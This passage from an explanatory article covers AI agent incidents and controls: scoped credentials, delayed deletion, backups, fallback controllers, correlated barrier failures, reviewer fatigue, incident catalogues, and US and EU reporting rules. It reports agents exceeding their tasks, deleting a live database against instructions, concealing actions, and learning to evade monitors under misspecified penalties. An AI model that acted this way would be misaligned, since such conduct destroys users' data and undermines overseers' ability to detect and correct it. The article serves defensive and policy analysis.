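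Tokens can also be set to expire after an hour, so that an old one left in a file is useless. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends short-lived credentials for every agent. This requires a system that issues new tokens securely. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like an untrusted account's.

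Separating the test and live systems more strictly would also have worked. PocketOS could have put staging in its own Railway account and kept production tokens off the machine where the agent worked. That would have meant paying for two sets of servers and keeping them similar enough for the tests to be useful. An allowlist, which limits an agent to specified network addresses, would have been less reliable here. If an agent needs Railway's API for staging, the allowlist has to include it, which also lets through production commands sent to the same address.

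With delayed deletion, the command would still have run, but the data would have been kept for another 48 hours, and Crane noticed the loss within minutes. The main drawback is the extra storage, which would be about 2% for a company that deletes 1% of its data every day. A delay is also a nuisance when somebody needs to erase private data quickly. It has to cover every way of destroying data, including overwriting every booking with a blank.

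Isolated backups limit how much data a mistake can destroy. If a company copies its data every $b$ hours, a deletion destroys at most the last $b$ hours of new data, and $b/2$ hours on average. With a nightly copy, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, but the copy it had available was three months old. The credential that can delete the original must not give access to the backup, which is easiest to ensure if another company stores the backup under a separate password. Somebody also has to practise restoring the backup, because an untested one may be incomplete.

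Rate limits cap how much an agent can do in a given time. If an agent can issue $r$ refunds an hour, each worth at most $v$, and a mistake goes unnoticed for $d$ hours, the loss can't exceed

$$r \times v \times d$$

If an agent can issue five refunds an hour of at most 50 euros each, and it takes eight hours for someone to notice a fault, the most that can be lost is 2,000 euros. PocketOS lost everything to one command, so a daily limit on how much data an agent can delete would have helped, but a limit on the number of commands would not. Any such limit may also stop the agent from working at the busiest times.

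Limits can also stop an agent from making an earlier mistake worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that when an agent repairs faulty services, one wrong decision can lead to further harmful actions. A rule that the agent must stop and call a person after two failed repairs would take little effort to add.

### A simple controller that can take over

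Blocking a command is enough when doing nothing is safe, but a moving machine may need something else to take control. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design for this. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a switch monitors the machine and gives control to a simpler controller when necessary. The simpler controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe.

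The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose an AI model steers a robot arm towards a person at speed $v$. The switch checks the distance every $\tau$ seconds, and the simple controller can only brake, which slows the arm at a rate $a$. The model can stay in control only while the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d > v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the arm moves at 1 metre per second, is checked every 0.05 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it can travel 5 centimetres before the next check and another 20 while stopping. The switch therefore has to act before the distance to the person falls below 25 centimetres. If it acts only at 10 centimetres, the arm will hit the person even though the verified brake works perfectly.

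Engineers can prove this without knowing anything about the model, because the calculation holds whatever the model does, as long as the arm can't exceed its speed limit. But they have to assume that the sensor measures the distance correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly recognise other vehicles without using AI itself. They propose backing up such a guard with simpler or different systems, ending with conventional parts that engineers can verify. For a car, this leaves a gap in its protection, because the simplest guards detect the least about traffic.

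A database needs only a simple version. Railway could run a short program that refuses to delete any volume a live service has used in the past day. This would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. Customers would need a way to override the program for legitimate deletions, and the agent must not be able to use that override. NIST, NSA and CISA warn developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses of this kind.

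### Why the arithmetic of several barriers is too optimistic

No barrier works every time, so engineers combine several. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are harmful, an automatic check misses 5% of those, and a human reviewer misses 10%. If the misses are independent, the share of commands that are harmful and get through is

$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.00005 = 0.005\%$$

An agent that issues 10,000 commands a day would produce 100 harmful ones, and one would get through about every two days.

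This result is far too low if the reviewer tends to miss the same commands as the automatic check, as two similar models can.

For example, suppose somebody has mistakenly labelled a live database as "staging". The agent deletes it because of the label, the automatic check reads the label and allows the deletion, and the reviewer reads it and approves. If only one in 20 of the agent's harmful commands has this cause, the share that gets through is

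$$0.01 \times (0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.10) \approx 0.055\%$$

That is 11 times the first estimate, or between five and six harmful commands a day. Improving both checks would barely help, because the wrong label now accounts for over 90% of the commands that get through.

The remedy is to add a barrier that doesn't depend on the same information. A 48-hour delay on every deletion would protect the mislabelled database because the delay doesn't depend on the label.

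### What human reviewers catch

Human approval seems the most natural barrier. The May 2026 guidance calls for it before irreversible operations such as payments and data deletion, according to a secondary summary, Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026).

A reviewer can only judge what the screen shows. The PocketOS command contained the word `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID, a string of letters and numbers. A reviewer who knew the agent was working in staging might well have approved it. A message such as "This deletes the database that customers are using now, and all its backups" would have been much harder to approve by mistake. Ordinary software has to look up those facts, because a message written by the agent would repeat the agent's mistake about the volume.

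Reviewers also get far too many commands to check. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays figures from BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing access. Over four weeks, coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request. Spending ten seconds checking each command would take over 3,500 hours, which is full-time work for about 22 people over those four weeks.

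Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming tool approved 93% of requests for permission. Careful users could also have a high approval rate. If 1% of commands were wrong and users rejected exactly those, they would approve 99%. The rate alone therefore can't establish that people approve without reading, though it is often taken as a sign of this. The number of harmful commands they approve matters more. Companies could measure it by occasionally inserting a harmless command that looks destructive, much as airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

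Experiments in other fields suggest that the result would be poor. People tend to accept a computer's advice even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

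People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Harmful commands are probably rarer than 1 in 100.

Neither experiment involved approving an agent's commands, and a deletion command may be easier to recognise than an abnormal scan, so the figures can't be applied directly to coding agents. But they make it risky to assume that a reviewer misses only 10% of harmful commands, particularly after approving 500 harmless ones.

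### Too little time and too little money

Experienced users often stop approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many had apparently switched from approving commands to watching the agent work.

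Watching an agent helps only if a person can notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before the damage is done. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop of more than 400 people warned that agents' failures may develop faster than people can respond.

Software can react faster, but stopping one computer may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an agent may have access to several tools and connected services, so responders also have to cancel its credentials. Developers also need to decide what happens when the monitoring fails. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want shutdown policies for this case. A sensible policy would be to stop the agent, as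 a train stops when its driver lets go of the safety pedal.

Maham and Küspert expected competition to push companies into reducing supervision. Supervision can cost a company more than it saves. Suppose a reviewer who costs 40 euros an hour spends a minute on each command, which comes to about 67 cents. One command in 20,000 would otherwise cause an accident that costs the agent's owner 10,000 euros, an average of 50 cents per command. Even a perfect reviewer would then cost the owner more than the accidents. If each accident also costs customers 10,000 euros, the total loss averages one euro per command and review is worthwhile overall, but the owner still saves money by dropping it unless customers can claim compensation or leave.

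The result changes if the reviewer sees only irreversible commands. Suppose these make up 1% of all commands and cause all the accidents. The owner then loses an average of 50 euros per irreversible command, so a 67-cent review is well worth paying for. The reviewer also has far fewer requests to read. Approval is therefore most useful once software has made as many actions as possible reversible, leaving only a few dangerous ones to review.

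### What an incident catalogue can show

Companies also need to learn from failures that get past their barriers. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR grades each case by how far the agent went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 cases, the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

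None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in a catalogue of known incidents. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or didn't report.

The selection of cases also affects the comparison of developers. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, compared with three from OpenAI. Because Anthropic had described more incidents in public, the counts don't show whether its models misbehaved more often, and they make companies that publish less look better.

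Like most incident records, METR's catalogue doesn't include the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring use in hours of work or tool calls, but the choice of unit can reverse the conclusion. Suppose reported incidents rise from 20 a month to 30 while agents' tool calls rise from 1 million to 3 million. Reported incidents per million tool calls fall from 20 to 10. But if the agents still did 100,000 tasks a month and used more tool calls for each, a customer's risk per task has risen by half.

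What counts as one incident is unclear. According to a TechRadar article, four developers disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026, but the article's own count is over 80. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700, depending on whether one counts attacks or agents. Incidents that trigger each other also make monthly totals fluctuate, so a sudden rise may come from one bad week.

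### The definition of a control incident

Definitions in US cybersecurity rules mostly describe an attack on a system. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that these definitions don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The term covers agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits of their task or human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

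The PocketOS deletion appears to fit the definition, even though the token was valid, because nobody told the agent to delete the volume and its instructions forbade it. The definition also covers cases where human error gave the agent its opportunity, so Anthropic's tests with an accidental internet connection could count as well. The agencies also include actions outside computing, such as moving machinery without authorisation. But the definition leaves out many accidents in which the AI hasn't escaped anyone's control, such as an agent wrongly refusing a customer free postage or a version of GPT-4o flattering its users.

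The definition also excludes actions caused by instructions that an attacker has hidden, for example in a web page. A BeyondTrust expert, whose article Lebanon24 summarises, objects that investigators often can't tell at the time why an agent acted. This is a fair criticism of using the definition during an emergency, when the first task is to cancel credentials whatever the cause. It matters less once investigators have read the logs.

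A TechRadar article criticises the practices for mainly addressing organisations that train or test agents, although many victims did neither. The document tells developers to notify affected organisations, but victims also need their own evidence. The article notes that companies typically keep logs for 90 days, and OpenAI notified Australia about the Medicare incident after 84. With that retention period, the Australian investigators would have had less than a week to save the earliest records.

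### Restarting after an incident

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the steps the agencies recommend taking before a developer restarts its agents. The developer should rebuild the system from versions it has verified, check that the monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions.

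This is stricter than what OpenAI did in early July 2026, when it repaired the known weaknesses and carried on. Its agents reached the internet again a day later. But a successful replay shows only that the controls stop one sequence of actions. ExecutiveGov reports that incidents can be hard to reproduce because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so the agent might try another route next time. Developers should therefore also test variations of the incident.

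Incidents during training need extra care. The agencies warn developers not to reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Suppose a developer penalises an agent every time a monitor catches it reading a forbidden file. The agent can avoid the penalty equally well by leaving the file alone or by reading it in a way the monitor misses. The penalty meant to fix the problem is then itself a misspecified reward, like those in the GenProg and hypothetical drug pump examples.

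### Which accidents companies have to report

The agencies' practices are voluntary, although National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had reporting duties specifically for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act contains two relevant duties, and California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53):

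| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Generally 15 days, 10 for a death, and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

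Under the EU Act, a serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply, so Article 73 would cover an accident like the power-grid one Maham and Küspert imagined. But the rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply in full, and a general coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 probably wouldn't require anyone to report the deletion at PocketOS. Article 55 could apply to Anthropic as the model's developer, but only if the temporary loss of a company's data counts as serious harm to property.

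SB 53 has a higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

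Nobody is known to have been hurt in the 2026 accidents at AI developers, so only the last category could apply. Whether it covers the attack on Hugging Face would depend on how much the agents deceived OpenAI and what that revealed about larger dangers. The law would probably not require a report on PocketOS. Both laws are designed for much worse accidents than most that have happened, so regulators who rely on them will learn little about common failures. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but the bill would also cover only part of the industry.

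### Near misses and non-punitive reporting

Companies can learn more from near misses than from accidents because near misses are more common. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* proposes a standard report that includes blocked attempts, since these show which barriers are working. For example, an agent might try to delete live data 200 times without any data being lost. If its permissions blocked 199 of the attempts, the other barriers were hardly needed. If the permissions blocked only 20 and the deletion delay saved the data in the other 180 cases, the company depends almost entirely on that delay.

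Eurasia Review suggests that an incident report record the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, how this was detected and contained, who was affected, and under what conditions work resumed. It should also separate the agent's observed actions from guesses about its intent. This would make cases easier to compare, though the author acknowledges that small companies may struggle with the cost of protected logs and careful investigations.

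Companies have little reason to volunteer such reports if a regulator can use them to impose fines. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine industries, found that few systems manage to both encourage learning and punish wrongdoing. US aviation splits these jobs between the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, and NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system that can keep reporters anonymous and offer them some legal protection.

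Aviation's system of anonymous reporting won't transfer perfectly to AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so removing a name from a report usually hides who wrote it. But only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and readers could easily identify OpenAI from a report about 1,200 agents in an ExploitGym test. Companies may still share more if the recipient promises not to publish their names. Two of the 44 cases in METR's catalogue came from developers that shared them anonymously.
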